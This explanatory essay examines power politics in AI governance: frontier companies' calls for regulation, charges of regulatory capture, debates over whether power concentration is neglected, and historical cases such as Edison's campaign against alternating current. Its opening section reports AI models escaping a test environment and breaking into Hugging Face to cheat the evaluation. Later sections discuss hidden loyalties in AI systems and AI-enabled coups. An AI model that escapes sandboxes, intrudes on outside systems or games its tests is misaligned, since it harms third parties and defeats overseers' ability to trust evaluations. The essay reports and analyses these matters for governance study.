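# Power politics in AI governance and the political use of technical safety problems

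## Power, incumbents and technical safety problems

In September 2026 two leading American AI companies asked the government to regulate their industry. On 9 September Chris Lehane (2026), writing for OpenAI, requested mandatory national safety rules in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*. Three days later Dario Amodei (2026), chief executive of its rival Anthropic, called on governments in *We Must Pace the Frontier* to require outside evaluators inside every leading AI company. David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's council of science and technology advisers, replied that the two firms could slow down without anyone's permission. If they held out for their preferred rules instead, he wrote in a post reproduced in Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff* (2026), "we'll know this was just another bid for regulatory capture".

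The exchange is part of the wider subject of who will control advanced AI and how the contest for that control shapes the rules that govern it. *Realpolitik* means conducting or analysing politics according to who holds power and what they want, ahead of stated principles. A realpolitik analyst would start with what OpenAI and the Trump administration each want, and consider their arguments later. This method helps analysts guess who will support a rule, but engineers have to find out whether an AI system can break out of a test.

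A *technical safety problem* is a way an AI system can cause harm that engineers can study, such as loss of control, misuse for cyberattacks or unreliable testing. The September requests followed such a problem in July 2026. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* that OpenAI's models escaped a secure test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform on which developers share AI models. They were apparently looking for information that would let them cheat on the test. Amodei concedes that nobody was hurt and that the economic damage was minimal, but he worries that within six to twelve months a more capable group of such systems could take over the entire internet through a network of hijacked computers.

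OpenAI and Anthropic are *frontier developers*, companies that train AI models at or near the highest level of capability. Both mostly sell access to models that stay on computers they control. Other developers release *open-weight models* by publishing the trained parameters, the numbers that determine how a model behaves. Others can then run and modify the model, and its developer can't take it back. Any safety rule that relies on a company monitoring its product is therefore hard to apply to open-weight models, which are also a cheap alternative to what the frontier developers sell.

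Sacks's charge, *regulatory capture*, means steering regulation away from the public interest and towards the interest of the regulated companies. *Brainrot* (2026) includes steering by other special interest groups. A company that prevents or weakens a rule has also captured regulation, though people often hear the term as a complaint about too many rules. OpenAI has faced both accusations. In April 2026, five months before Sacks's post, *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence is so big* (Goldman, 2026) reported on critics who saw the company's policy ideas as a cover for "regulatory nihilism".

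### Who the incumbents are

An *incumbent* is a firm, government or institution that holds a strong position and can lose it to newcomers or rivals. The three kinds of incumbent in AI are frontier developers, large technology firms and investors, and governments, and they have different interests.

Frontier developers have the most direct stake in safety rules. A rule that costs every company the same sum is easiest for the largest to bear. Sacks made this point again on 30 November, when Amodei and OpenAI's leaders renewed their requests, calling audits and assessments "fixed costs that big labs can absorb". A reputation for caution may also attract capital. In the Associated Press's *Anthropic and OpenAI sound alarm on AI safety*, Harrison Rolfes, an analyst at the research firm PitchBook, says the companies are building "a wall or a moat" by presenting themselves to investors as the safest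 bet.

The companies also have a good deal to lose. OpenAI says that its tighter safeguards have brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". VandeHei and Allen (2026) report in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* that Amodei now wants the government to have authority to block training or releases, which would give a regulator a veto over his company's main product. Eleven weeks after Amodei's first essay, VandeHei and Allen found no new laws and no real enforcement, so the companies' requests have earned them no protection so far, and the gains that critics describe are still forecasts.

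The large technology firms and investors around the frontier developers have more mixed interests. Nvidia sells the chips on which AI models run, so a slower race could reduce its orders. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, told Trump that there had been excessive alarmism and that companies could choose to pace themselves. Yet Rolfes counts Nvidia and Google among the firms that could profit from the leaders' dominance, through deals to supply them with computing power. Google is also a frontier developer itself. Meta releases open-weight models, and Townhall's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026) names it as the competitor most exposed to a federal approval process. That is an opponent's reading, but the conflict of interest it describes is plausible.

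Investors' interests depend on their holdings, since Anthropic's shareholders gain if smaller rivals fall behind and those rivals' backers lose. The Associated Press describes Sacks as a venture capitalist. Scrutiny of what Amodei stands to gain from a rule should extend to what its opponents stand to gain without it.

Governments are incumbents that can lose power both to foreign states and to the companies they are meant to govern. AI has driven much of recent American growth, according to the Associated Press, and Trump has struck deals that tie the economy more closely to the industry's success. A president in that position benefits politically from fast development and suffers politically from a visible slowdown, but he also suffers if a system causes a disaster that his officials could have prevented.

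In *Regulating AI*, Steven Callander (2025) argues that governments can gradually lose the ability to regulate a new technology. Policymakers learn what harm it does mainly by letting people use it. Meanwhile, the industry grows and gains political power through employees who vote, a message the public likes, money for campaigns, and a presence in the districts that decide elections. By the time officials know which rule they want, the industry may be strong enough to block it. The first companies to enter the market also enter politics first, and can lobby for standards that favour their own technical approach over a newcomer's. Callander offers little data on AI itself to support this argument. He cites cryptocurrency as an industry that has already turned market value into influence, having become the largest political contributor in the 2024 American elections.

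### Neglect and misuse are separate claims

People who discuss power and AI often conflate two claims. The first is that people who think about the future of advanced AI neglect power politics. The second is that incumbents use technical safety problems for political ends. The claims are easy to conflate because both are complaints that power has escaped scrutiny, but either can be true while the other is false.

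Even if every company proposed only remedies for safety problems that favoured nobody, researchers might still work hard on making AI systems obedient and hardly at all on whom the systems would obey. This neglect would let power gather around whoever owned the best models, even though nobody had misused safety problems to gain it.

Companies could also exploit safety problems constantly while everybody talks about it, so evidence of misuse is not evidence of neglect. The autumn of 2026 was somewhat like this, at least in how much people talked. Sacks answered Amodei within a day, and the Associated Press asked outright what the companies had to gain. The companies also raised the subject of power themselves. Lehane promised that a public framework would "reduce, not increase, the concentration of power", and Amodei had written in January, in the essay that Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026)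 describes, that humanity was about to receive "almost unimaginable power". None of this refutes the claim of neglect, because suspicion of two chief executives is far from a worked-out account of who would govern with such systems, and how.

Misuse and neglect can still feed each other. Sarah Shoker, who used to lead OpenAI's geopolitics team, told the Associated Press that talk of threats to humanity's existence pushes aside present dangers such as the military use of AI, where the systems already help to kill people. If she is right, a company that steers the conversation towards a future loss of control also steers it away from what states do with AI now, and misuse would then produce neglect. This is a hypothesis about cause and effect that needs its own evidence.

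### Three questions to ask of any proposal

The disputes are easier to handle when divided into three questions: whether the danger is real, whether the proposed remedy reduces it, and who gains power or money from the remedy. Answering one does not settle the others. Much of the quarrel in September came from people who worked out who would gain from a remedy and believed they had also settled whether the danger was real.

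In August 2026, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, the state's law on frontier AI, which the company had lobbied against a year earlier. The law requires AI companies with annual revenue of $500 million or more to publish a plan for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks. They must also report incidents to the state, generally within 15 days when a loss of control causes injury or damage, and within 24 hours when there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. OpenAI wanted the law to also require companies to monitor models during development and to have stronger cybersecurity throughout.

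The danger was real, since OpenAI's own models had just demonstrated it. The remedy at least targets the right stage, because the models attacked Hugging Face during an internal evaluation, before any release. A law that relies on reports after the event does little then. It is less clear how much monitoring would help, since somebody still has to act on an alarm in time.

Quiroz-Gutierrez quotes Darren Kimura, whose company AI Squared specialises in AI control systems. Kimura argues that the extra staff, technology and review committees would burden "smaller upstarts" and shield OpenAI from competition. His own firm might expect more business under such a rule, so he isn't obviously arguing from self-interest. The revenue threshold exempts most of those upstarts for now, so the rule would have this effect only if lawmakers extended the duties to smaller companies or a newcomer grew large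 enough to be covered. Kimura also thinks the protections may be necessary.

His remark suggests a table that sorts cases by whether the remedy is self-serving and whether the danger exists. A remedy is *self-serving* if it leaves its proposer with more money or power than they would otherwise have, whatever the motive. Gregory Dickinson (2026) thinks legislators habitually overreact to new technologies. In *Law Proofing the Future*, he counts novels, comic books and video games among the many targets of past moral panics.

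| | Remedy is self-serving | Remedy is not self-serving |
|---|---|---|
| **Danger is real** | After its models attack Hugging Face, OpenAI asks for monitoring duties that it can afford more easily than smaller rivals could. | A developer must notify any organisation whose systems its models have broken into. |
| **Danger is not real** | A maker of translation software claims that small translation models could escape human control, and asks for a licence that newcomers can't afford. | Parents who mistakenly believe that comic books corrupt children ask for limits on their sale, and gain neither money nor power. |

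The translation firm is invented because putting an actual AI company in that cell would require showing that the danger was not real, and people disagree about that for the gravest dangers. Trump has called talk of risks to humanity a "hoax" designed to help China, and anyone who believes him will move the September requests down a row. The notification duty is a real proposal from OpenAI. It places little burden on a company unless its models break into something, so OpenAI could not easily use it against well-behaved competitors, although it may still earn some goodwill for suggesting it.

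The table doesn't cover the second question, whether the remedy works. A rule may reduce the danger a great deal even if it is self-serving, or do nothing even if it is disinterested. Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in 2024 over safety concerns, is among the people most convinced of the danger and among the harshest critics of the proposals. He fears that AI could help bring about engineered pandemics or nuclear war, but he told Associated Press that the companies' talk serves to "dissipate and redirect" the political will for action. Sacks attacks the same proposals from the opposite side, and Associated Press reports that he has dismissed calls for a slowdown as fearmongering from the "Doomer Industrial Complex". He granted in his September post, however, that he doesn't see what the companies see in their laboratories.

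### What counts as a political end

"Political ends" covers more than profit. The most familiar is market protection, where a company supports a rule that keeps competitors small or raises their costs. Another is freedom from oversight, which leads companies to oppose rules. In August 2025, OpenAI (2025) wrote to California's governor, Gavin Newsom, to oppose a "patchwork" of state rules, and asked him to imagine winning the Space Race under state-by-state regulation. It also warned him about compliance costs: "Large firms can absorb those costs; early-stage teams often cannot." A year later, when OpenAI wanted more rules, its critics made the same argument against it.

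A third end is control over rivals. Sacks accuses Anthropic and OpenAI of wanting their favoured evaluators "to police competitors who aren't even at the frontier". In his text, Lehane asks for something narrower: duties for a "handful" of well-resourced laboratories, with start-ups and small developers exempt and no policy on open weights covertly included. On paper that answers much of the charge, but a start-up that caught up would face the full set of duties at about the time it became a serious competitor. A fourth end is influence over the state itself, through campaign money or through being the people whom officials consult. Conrad Stosz, a former head of the federal centre that tests AI models, observes that the companies want to set their own auditing terms and choose who grades them, and aren't asking for more oversight from that centre.

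Safety rules can favor incumbents without anyone acting in bad faith. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which opposes a central AI regulator, grants that capture need not be "corrupt". An engineer who has watched a model escape from a test will recommend the safeguards her own company has built, because she has seen them work. If legislators copy them into law, rivals must pay for safeguards that her company already has, though she may never have thought about the rivals. Even a hostile essay, The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel*, accepts that Amodei may have "some benevolent intentions" before it turns to who benefits.

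Sincerity is also hard to judge from behaviour. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) says that Anthropic has at many points given up revenue or substantial parts of its commercial lead for its mission. The company recently delayed the start of training for its next model by six weeks, a real sacrifice in a race this close. But Sacks had argued in September that giving up some raw power for reliability was "simply good business", since customers want predictable products and a damaging cyberattack would expose the companies to lawsuits. The delay could therefore reflect commitment to the mission or commercial interest.

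## Whether power politics is neglected in thinking about advanced AI

People who call a subject neglected may mean that few researchers work on it, that it gets little funding, that little is written about it, or that what is written analyses it badly. One of these can be true without the others. For example, a subject can attract many essays that repeat the same weak argument, or a few good researchers can make a lot of progress with a small grant. Each claim also needs a standard of comparison. A few dozen specialists would be plenty for an obscure branch of mathematics, but very few for a problem that could determine who governs the world.

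It also matters whether the complaint is about analysis or action. A political scientist who works out how an AI company could gain a hold over a ministry is analysing power, while a lobbyist who tries to secure or prevent that hold is taking part in a struggle for it. Many researchers would happily do the analysis but want no part in the struggle. The best-known dispute about neglect is about whether that reluctance also weakens their analysis.

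### Critch's blind spot

The AI researcher Andrew Critch started the dispute with *Power dynamics as a blind spot or blurry spot* (2021). He wrote about the rationality community, which gathers around the web forum LessWrong and tries to improve how people reason, and the effective altruism movement, which tries to do the most good with limited resources. Much of the early work on *alignment*, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend, came from these two groups.

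Critch argued that both communities had become systematically biased towards ignoring power. He worried especially about what he called "multi/multi" settings, in which several powerful AI systems serve several people or institutions with different aims. AI researchers with no ties to these communities were easier to interest in the subject. Some LessWrong readers told him this suggested the subject probably wasn't important, since people who reason so carefully weren't studying it. Critch thought the communities' history better explained the difference in interest.

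Part of the silence was deliberate, because influential people in the rationality community feared that asking whose values a powerful AI would serve would start companies and states fighting over the answer. Critch quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Singularity Institute, which was later renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and once accounted for a significant share of public discussion about AI's future. Yudkowsky recalled having to defend a fragile sense of common purpose every time "some wise fool" asked whom a friendly AI would be friendly to. By 2021 the companies were rivals and governments had declared AI important, so Critch saw no further use in keeping quiet. One commenter thought this excused the community too easily, since anyone could have seen in 1995 that competition would shape how AI turned out.

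Critch also recalls telling other graduate students, around 2010 to 2013, that AI could threaten humanity's existence. They would ask who got to decide how safe it should be, and the conversation would drift away from the threat, so he came to resist anyone who raised such questions. By 2015 he believed that conflicts between AI's owners could contribute to a catastrophe, and when he said so, others resisted him in the same way.

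Critch also points to an aversion to politics. "Politics is the Mind-Killer" is among the most cited essays on LessWrong; by Critch's count, 32 posts with a score of at least 32 from readers refer to it. The essay warns that people "go funny in the head" when they discuss politics, though it doesn't tell anyone to ignore the subject. Readers who doubt themselves may then avoid discussing politics and get no practice at it, and the community may come to attract people who dislike the subject. At least five intellectuals Critch respected had told him they found it difficult to think about topics on which their friends or colleagues disagreed with them.

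Two more causes concern the research itself. MIRI's 2015 agenda dealt with a single AI system serving a single principal (the person or body it works for), the simple case a mathematician would start with. But critics were then dismissing the whole field, and Andrew Ng, a prominent AI researcher, compared its concerns to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. MIRI's supporters may have defended the simple version of the problem for so long that they forgot it was simplified. The second cause is that people tend to regard a problem as unreal until they can picture a solution. This had made it harder for MIRI to interest others in alignment, and Critch thought it was now making it harder to interest people in cooperation between AI systems.

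Critch labels much of this as personal experience or speculation, and the evidence is thin: a citation count and some private conversations. Commenters offered more ordinary explanations. One was that problems involving many parties are harder, so fewer people attempt them in any field. One alignment researcher wrote that both problems urgently needed work but that he had something intelligent to say about only one of them. That division of labour isn't neglect as long as someone works on the other problem.

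### Christiano's reply

Paul Christiano, a leading alignment researcher, replied that Critch had conflated two activities. One is studying conflict and how it affects humanity's ability to get what everyone wants, for example by asking how AI systems with different owners might bargain. The other is studying how to shift the balance of power and acting on the findings. Christiano thought his community did an unusual amount of work on conflict and unusually little on shifting power.

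For work on conflict, his rough estimate was that fewer than 2% of the papers at NeurIPS 2020, a major machine-learning conference, concerned scenarios with multiple AI systems, compared with about 10 to 20% of his own community's work. He counted game theory among AIs, alignment schemes with several principals, and designs that let one organisation give assurances to another. These figures are impressions, and they aren't directly comparable, because the conference figure covers published papers from all of machine learning while the community figure also includes discussion. But the gap is large enough that it would remain even if the estimates were quite inaccurate.

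Christiano readily admitted that his community avoided trying to shift power. He preferred work that benefits everyone, especially work that reduces the risk of a disaster in which nobody gets what they want. Outside his community, he wrote, there is heavy social pressure to turn conversations about alignment into conversations about who should be in charge, and researchers in universities and industry were finding that pressure harder to resist. He feared that if everyone treated the two subjects as one, the separate and possibly expensive work of getting better at alignment would suffer.

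Critch agreed that his community was "clearly over-performing" ordinary AI researchers but said that this comparison missed his point. He said the community was underperforming the people who would actually shape the future, many of whom are very good at moving power around, and that it tended to look down on that skill. He then described how reluctance to act could damage thought. In his account, people fear manipulation and see any action chosen for its effect on the balance of power as manipulation. They avoid such actions, then avoid asking which would work, and finally avoid asking how power operates at all.

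If people do behave that way, Christiano's distinction between analysis and action doesn't show that the analysis is unaffected. Christiano thought the mechanism could plausibly explain why people avoid power struggles, but found it a stretch to say it makes them think less about conflict. Neither man proposed a way to test it. Christiano has better evidence on how much attention conflict gets, but Critch's claim is about skill, which the percentage of papers on the subject doesn't measure. A community could write constantly about bargaining between hypothetical AI systems and still misjudge the chief executives it has to deal with.

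### Seeking power while avoiding the subject

Richard Ngo, who then worked at OpenAI, described the AI safety community as "structurally power-seeking" in *Towards more cooperative AI safety strategies* (2024), meaning that it tends to act in ways that greatly increase its power, whatever its members' motives. It raises a lot of money, places people in governments and companies, tries to shape the values of AI systems, and prefers to hire people who share its concerns. Ngo thought it did this more than most advocacy groups because its members judge actions by their consequences, feel that time is short, and focus on elites.

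Outsiders can't easily check motives, so many judge a proposal by what it would do to the balance of power. Ngo thinks this is sensible in a world where people often invent their arguments after deciding what they want. But it means good reasons don't prevent a backlash. His examples include anger at companies that withheld their models, criticism of billionaire philanthropy, and the rise of an accelerationist movement built around open-source AI. He expects power struggles over AI to get harder as more people come to see control of AI as a form of power, since the newcomers will include people who are extremely good at winning them.

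He therefore advised safety advocates to do work that outsiders could accept as legitimate, such as informing the public or designing checks on concentrated power. He told them to care less about whether officials already feared AI and more about whether they were competent. In a later addition, which he thought might be the most important point in practice, he warned against believing it is one's job to *ensure* that AI goes well. Someone who believes this will try to control other people and provoke their resistance, then become more worried and try harder to control them.

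Sacks's charge of regulatory capture fits this pattern closely. Yet a later commenter beneath Ngo's post calls his advice nearly irrelevant. The commenter argues that American voters are so thoroughly sorted into two camps that any prominent issue will split along party lines unless the electoral system changes. Safety advocates would then have to choose between obscurity and polarisation, however cooperative they were. The commenter doesn't dispute Ngo's description of the backlash, and may be too fatalistic, since Sacks and Kokotajlo both opposed the companies' proposals, which doesn't fit a simple party split. But there is still a gap in Ngo's advice, because a legitimate campaign can become partisan.

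Ngo later became much harsher. In *What just happened?* he accuses alignment researchers of having been afraid to criticise powerful people, and of giving Sam Altman, and to a lesser extent Amodei, the benefit of the doubt for years while both pursued "enormously power-seeking strategies". He admits that he once voted down a post about this, apparently because he was scared of alienating OpenAI. This is a participant's account, written with hindsight, but it helps explain how the community could be both power-seeking, as Ngo said in 2024, and bad at thinking about power, as Critch had said in 2021. A community that wants influence inside AI companies has a reason not to look too closely at those companies' aims.

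### The view that engineering decides nearly everything

Some alignment researchers would call all of this a distraction. In *We're all in this together* (2023), Tamsin Leake argues that conflict, economics and politics will determine very little of what the future contains. She thinks it depends on whether people work out how to build an aligned superintelligent AI, which would give everyone a very good future, before they work out how to build an unaligned one, which would kill everyone. The details of the good future would depend on who launched the aligned system, but Leake expects that people would be happy with the result from any of the likely candidates. She regards the developers who are making disaster more likely as confused, since they would die in it too, and thinks they should be reasoned with rather than treated as enemies.

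*Some biases and selection effects in AI risk discourse* makes a similar argument about people who ask "aligned to whom". It acknowledges that one person's utopia may be another's nightmare, but takes a "somewhat optimistic" view of the people now likely to launch an advanced AI system. It adds that most people who raise the question would work on alignment instead if they understood the situation.

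The argument depends on how much worse the future would be under a bad owner. Suppose extinction scores 0 and the best future scores 100. If the future under the worst likely owner of an aligned superintelligence would score 90, then replacing that owner gains at most 10 points, while solving alignment gains at least 90. If it would score 10, replacing that owner could gain as much as solving alignment does under a tolerable one. Leake's conclusion holds only in the first case, and confidence in the character of a few executives is weak support for assuming it.

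Tetraspace, in *Alignment to Evil*, reaches the opposite conclusion from similar premises. A superintelligence could steer the world towards any narrow target, so an organisation that solved the rest of alignment could choose the target. The more completely its engineers succeed, the more the organisation's intentions matter. If it cared only about what its own members thought a good idea, everyone else would lose out.

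Politics also affects whether the engineers succeed. Safety researchers need time and computing power, and a company in a close race may give them neither, which is why Amodei says he wants governments to set the pace. In a talk, *Sociotechnical AI safety*, the AI researcher David Krueger describes a further difficulty. Nobody has much reason to deploy a badly aligned system, because it isn't useful. As alignment improves, the system becomes useful while it is still imperfectly aligned, and people start to rely on it. Krueger calls this period the "ditch of danger". Partial progress on alignment could therefore increase the risk from deployed systems, depending on how much restraint the people deploying them show.

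Leake is right that a struggle over who controls AI is pointless if nobody can control it. Alignment is therefore a precondition for a good outcome, but this doesn't show how much the choice of controller matters once AI is aligned, and it is no reason to put off studying that question until then.

### Research on who would rule

Several researchers have studied power politics in AI, and this work began before Critch's complaint. Allan Dafoe's *AI Governance: A Research Agenda* (2018), written at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, made AI politics one of three research areas, alongside the technical landscape and ideal governance. It covered domestic politics, economic competition between countries, and international security, and it listed lasting totalitarianism among the dangers.

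In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues argue that humanity could lose control without a coup or an AI rebellion. Economies, cultures and states have served people fairly well partly because they needed people as workers, consumers, soldiers and citizens. As AI takes over those roles, institutions would lose the incentive to respond to human wishes. This could happen without anyone deciding on it, since each employer or ministry that replaced its staff might be acting reasonably.

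Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar (2025) consider deliberate seizures of power in *AI-Enabled Coups*, published by the research organisation Forethought. They identify three dangers: AI systems loyal to a single leader, hidden loyalties that developers build into systems sold for other purposes, and exclusive access to the most capable models. They argue that overthrowing a government has so far required many accomplices, any of whom may refuse, but that a commander with an obedient AI workforce might need hardly any.

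*Extreme power concentration*, a guide from the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, brings these lines of work together. It divides the routes to extreme power into seizing institutions, accumulating wealth, and interfering with people's ability to understand what is happening. The routes reinforce one another. For example, a company that supplied most of a government's tax revenue would have great influence over officials, who would have less reason to please voters. If it also supplied the AI advisers that officials and voters consulted, few people might notice the change. The guide calls these scenarios speculative and rates interference with public understanding as the least studied route.

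The guide also gives reasons to hesitate. A single dominant developer would have no rivals to race against, so it could be careful, and fewer people would have access to dangerous capabilities. Publicising ways to seize power may give ideas to those who want it, or lead everyone to try to seize it first. A measure may also shift power from one party to another. Stronger government oversight, for example, makes a coup by a company harder but could make one by officials easier. 80,000 Hours still recommends the work, but advises most people to keep the risk in mind rather than work on it directly for now.

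### The realists

Other writers focus on rivalry between states. Realists in international relations hold that states compete for power and security because no authority stands above them. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, applies this outlook to AI in *Situational Awareness* (2024). He predicts that AI could match human AI researchers by about 2027, and that superintelligence would soon follow and give its holder a decisive military advantage. He concludes that the United States must stay ahead of China and protect its laboratories from spies, and he expects the government to take charge of developing superintelligence.

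Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang agree in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that the stakes are that high, but think an open bid for dominance would fail. They expect that a state that saw a rival about to gain control of the world through AI would sabotage the project, first with cyberattacks and if necessary by striking data centres. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after nuclear mutual assured destruction. Their strategy combines this deterrent with efforts to keep dangerous AI from terrorists and to strengthen a country's own industry.

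Jim Mitre and Joel Predd of RAND, a research organisation that has long advised the American military, are more cautious. Their paper *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems* (2025) lists a sudden decisive weapon as one of five possibilities, along with a broad shift in the balance of power, amateurs who can build weapons of mass destruction, AI systems that act on their own, and instability on the way to advanced AI. They want policies that will work whichever of these happen.

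Critics, including other RAND analysts, have objected to the comparison with nuclear deterrence. In nuclear deterrence, a state threatens to retaliate after an attack that everybody would notice, whereas in the AI version it threatens to attack first, based on guesses about how far a rival's secret research has advanced. A government that guessed wrong could start a war over a program that was making little progress, and one that feared sabotage might hide its work or hurry to finish it. Aschenbrenner's critics add that describing a race as unavoidable can help to cause one.

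These authors have interests too. Wang was then running Scale AI, a company with Pentagon contracts, and Aschenbrenner later founded an investment fund named after his essay. Ngo reports in *What just happened?* that the fund invested $400 million to relieve a bottleneck in chip production. These interests don't make the authors' forecasts wrong, and the authors clearly don't ignore power. Their weakness is that they mostly ask which country will win, and say less about who inside that country would give the orders. Aschenbrenner does address this, and trusts a government's chain of command and constitutional checks more than he trusts a company's chief executive. But those checks rely partly on soldiers and officials who can refuse unlawful orders, and researchers who study coups ask how well the checks would work once AI systems have replaced those people.

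### People, money, writing and quality

Stephen McAleese's *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) gives the best available head count for the wider field. He estimates that about 600 people work full-time on technical AI safety and 500 on non-technical work such as policy, governance and advocacy. His 2022 estimates were 300 and 100, so the non-technical group is now almost as large as the technical one. He counts staff at organisations he recognises as working on AI safety. A researcher at one of them objected that this misses many people in universities and elsewhere who do the same work without calling it AI safety.

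Far fewer people work specifically on power. 80,000 Hours knows of "a few dozen people at a handful of organisations" working to reduce the risk of AI-enabled power concentration, and says that even fewer do so full-time. It still gave this figure in September 2026, but its account of funding was a year old by then, so the head count may be too. If "a few dozen" means 25 to 55, that is 2 to 5% of McAleese's total. The ratio is crude, because the two sources count differently and some governance researchers study power without calling it that. 80,000 Hours acknowledges that many more people in governments, courts, universities and campaign groups oppose concentrated power that doesn't depend on AI, and their work on monopolies or elections may also matter for AI. Judged by head count, AI-enabled power concentration is neglected compared with technical safety and with AI governance as a whole,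 but concentrated power in general is not neglected.

Funding has followed a similar course and may be changing faster. As of September 2025, 80,000 Hours knew of only one public round of grants on the subject, worth $4 million, though it said more was available privately. In 2026 the grantmaker Longview Philanthropy published a *Request for proposals on extreme power concentration*, covering twelve areas from secret loyalties in AI systems to the command of autonomous weapons. It expected typical grants to run between $100,000 and $2 million a year, so ten at the top of that range would total $20 million annually. Applications closed on 2 July, too recently for the grants to have produced much research. Even $20 million a year would be small for a danger that Longview thinks could take a hard-to-reverse turn within five years, and small beside the budgets of companies and campaigners trying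 to win power over AI.

Both organisations have a reason to describe the field as neglected. Longview was looking for applicants, and 80,000 Hours recommends problems partly because they are neglected. The claim is still plausible, because anyone who knew of a large group of such researchers could disprove it by naming them.

The claim that too little has been written about power politics is the weakest of the complaints. Dafoe had surveyed the subject by 2018, and books' worth of argument about coups, disempowerment and rivalry with China have appeared since 2024. The September 2026 quarrel brought the subject into ordinary politics, but most of that argument is about who gains from a particular rule over the next few years. Far fewer writers ask who would command AI systems that had replaced most officials and soldiers.

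The complaint about quality has the most force. One commenter on Critch's post warned that "power" is a vague summary word that doesn't help anyone build a working model, and suggested studying bargaining instead. Another answered that power partly depends on what people believe about it. Officials obey a leader because they expect other officials to obey, so a rumour can bring a government down. A third thought existing theories of bargaining and threats could handle such cases. Five years later, researchers still hadn't agreed on how to measure the problem. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks, lists a project to build an index of how AI concentrates power under different kinds of government. Longview says it lacks detailed forecasts of how this concentration would unfold.

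Researchers also disagree about who should work together on the subject. *We are fighting a shared battle* argues that the same companies would be responsible for existential and everyday harms, and that much the same measures would prevent both, so people worried about either should form a coalition. Such a coalition would include people with more experience of political struggle than alignment researchers have. It might also create the pressure that Christiano feared, with every technical discussion turning into a dispute about who should be in charge.

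Weak analysis matters in practice because measures against concentrated power can themselves concentrate it. Longview suggests, among other measures, an independent registry that would let anyone check an AI model's parameters for tampering. Combined with controls on training data and computing power, the registry could reveal that a company had secretly made its model loyal to its founder. Longview warns that a state could use the same measures to control which models people may train.

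## How a technical danger becomes a demand for regulation

A proposal such as Longview's model registry can wait years before a legislature considers it. Safety rules tend to reach that stage by a common route. Someone notices a danger, names it and identifies a cause. Someone, often a different person, then proposes a remedy. Allies take up the remedy, and officials adopt it when they get an opportunity. An incumbent can influence every step, but it has the most influence while people are deciding on the cause, because the cause determines which remedies seem relevant. If people blame an electrocution on the type of current rather than on a badly insulated wire, for example, they will ask for a ban on that current instead of better insulation.

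### Problems, policies and politics

The political scientist John Kingdon gave the standard account of timing in *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), after 247 interviews with people working on American health and transport policy. He described three streams that run largely independently. The *problem stream* contains the conditions that officials have come to think they should fix, perhaps because of a worrying statistic or a *focusing event* such as a plane crash. In the *policy stream*, specialists circulate and revise proposals, often long before anyone needs them. The *politics stream* consists of the public mood, pressure from organised groups, and changes of government.

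A *policy window* opens when a crisis or an election makes officials receptive. Kingdon's *policy entrepreneurs*, people who invest time, money or reputation in a proposal, then try to attach it to a current problem before the window closes. The winning proposal therefore often predates the window, and its author may have written it for another problem. This favours incumbents even when they are honest, since they can pay staff to keep proposals ready between crises. Kingdon's model is better at explaining past laws than at predicting new ones, because almost any successful law can be described afterwards as the joining of his three streams of problems, policies and politics.

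Kingdon studied ordinary politics, while *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998), by Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde, describes how an issue leaves it through *securitization*. Someone presents the issue as a threat to survival, and an audience accepts measures it would normally refuse, such as secrecy or emergency powers. The *referent object* is whatever the speaker says must survive, such as a nation or humanity. The *securitizing actor* makes the claim, and the *audience* accepts or rejects it. *Functional actors* affect the issue without playing either role, as a polluting company does in a dispute about environmental security. If the audience isn't persuaded, the speaker has made only a *securitizing move*.

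The choice of referent object also affects which policies seem justified. Presenting advanced AI as a threat to humanity's survival gives rival companies and countries a reason to slow down together, while presenting a nation's rivals as the threat to its survival gives it a reason to develop the same technology faster. The theory leaves open whether the threat exists, so showing that somebody has securitized an issue doesn't show that they exaggerated. It also sets a high bar for what counts as securitization. OpenAI's request for a federal statute is ordinary politics by this definition, however alarming the accompanying warnings. An exemption from competition law that let rivals agree to slow down would come closer to securitization.

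### Edison against alternating current

Thomas Edison tried to steer every step by which a technical danger becomes a demand for regulation. From 1882 his company lit part of New York with direct current, which flows one way, at about 110 volts. That was fairly safe, but the cost of copper limited each station to customers within about a mile. In 1886 George Westinghouse began selling alternating current, which reverses direction many times a second. A transformer can raise its voltage for transmission and lower it for use in homes, so one station can serve a much larger area. By the end of 1887 Westinghouse had 68 stations to Edison's 121, and Edison's salesmen were losing bids to cheaper alternating current systems.

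New York's street lamps ran at thousands of volts on badly insulated overhead wires, and bankrupt companies had left their old wires hanging among them. In the spring of 1888, these wires killed a fifteen-year-old boy, a clerk and a lineman within weeks of each other.

An engineer named Harold Brown then blamed alternating current itself, and in a circular of December 1888 he called it the "executioner's current". Edison had lent him a laboratory and instruments. At Columbia College, Brown gave a dog shocks of direct current of up to 1,000 volts, which it survived, and then killed it with 330 volts of alternating current. Critics said the earlier shocks had weakened the dog, so four days later he killed three more with alternating current alone. In December he killed four calves and a horse in front of the press and a committee that was advising New York on electric executions. The committee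 recommended alternating current. Edison encouraged people to associate alternating current with execution, and Smithsonian Magazine's *Edison vs. Westinghouse* quotes him telling a reporter that for killing a man "the current should come from an alternating machine".

Brown was right that, at equal voltage, alternating current at the frequencies power companies use is more likely to stop the heart than direct current. But Westinghouse's transformers delivered a lower voltage indoors than Edison's system did, so equal voltage was the wrong comparison for a householder. Brown also claimed that Westinghouse's systems had killed 30 people, but a trade magazine investigated and could attribute at most two of the deaths to them.

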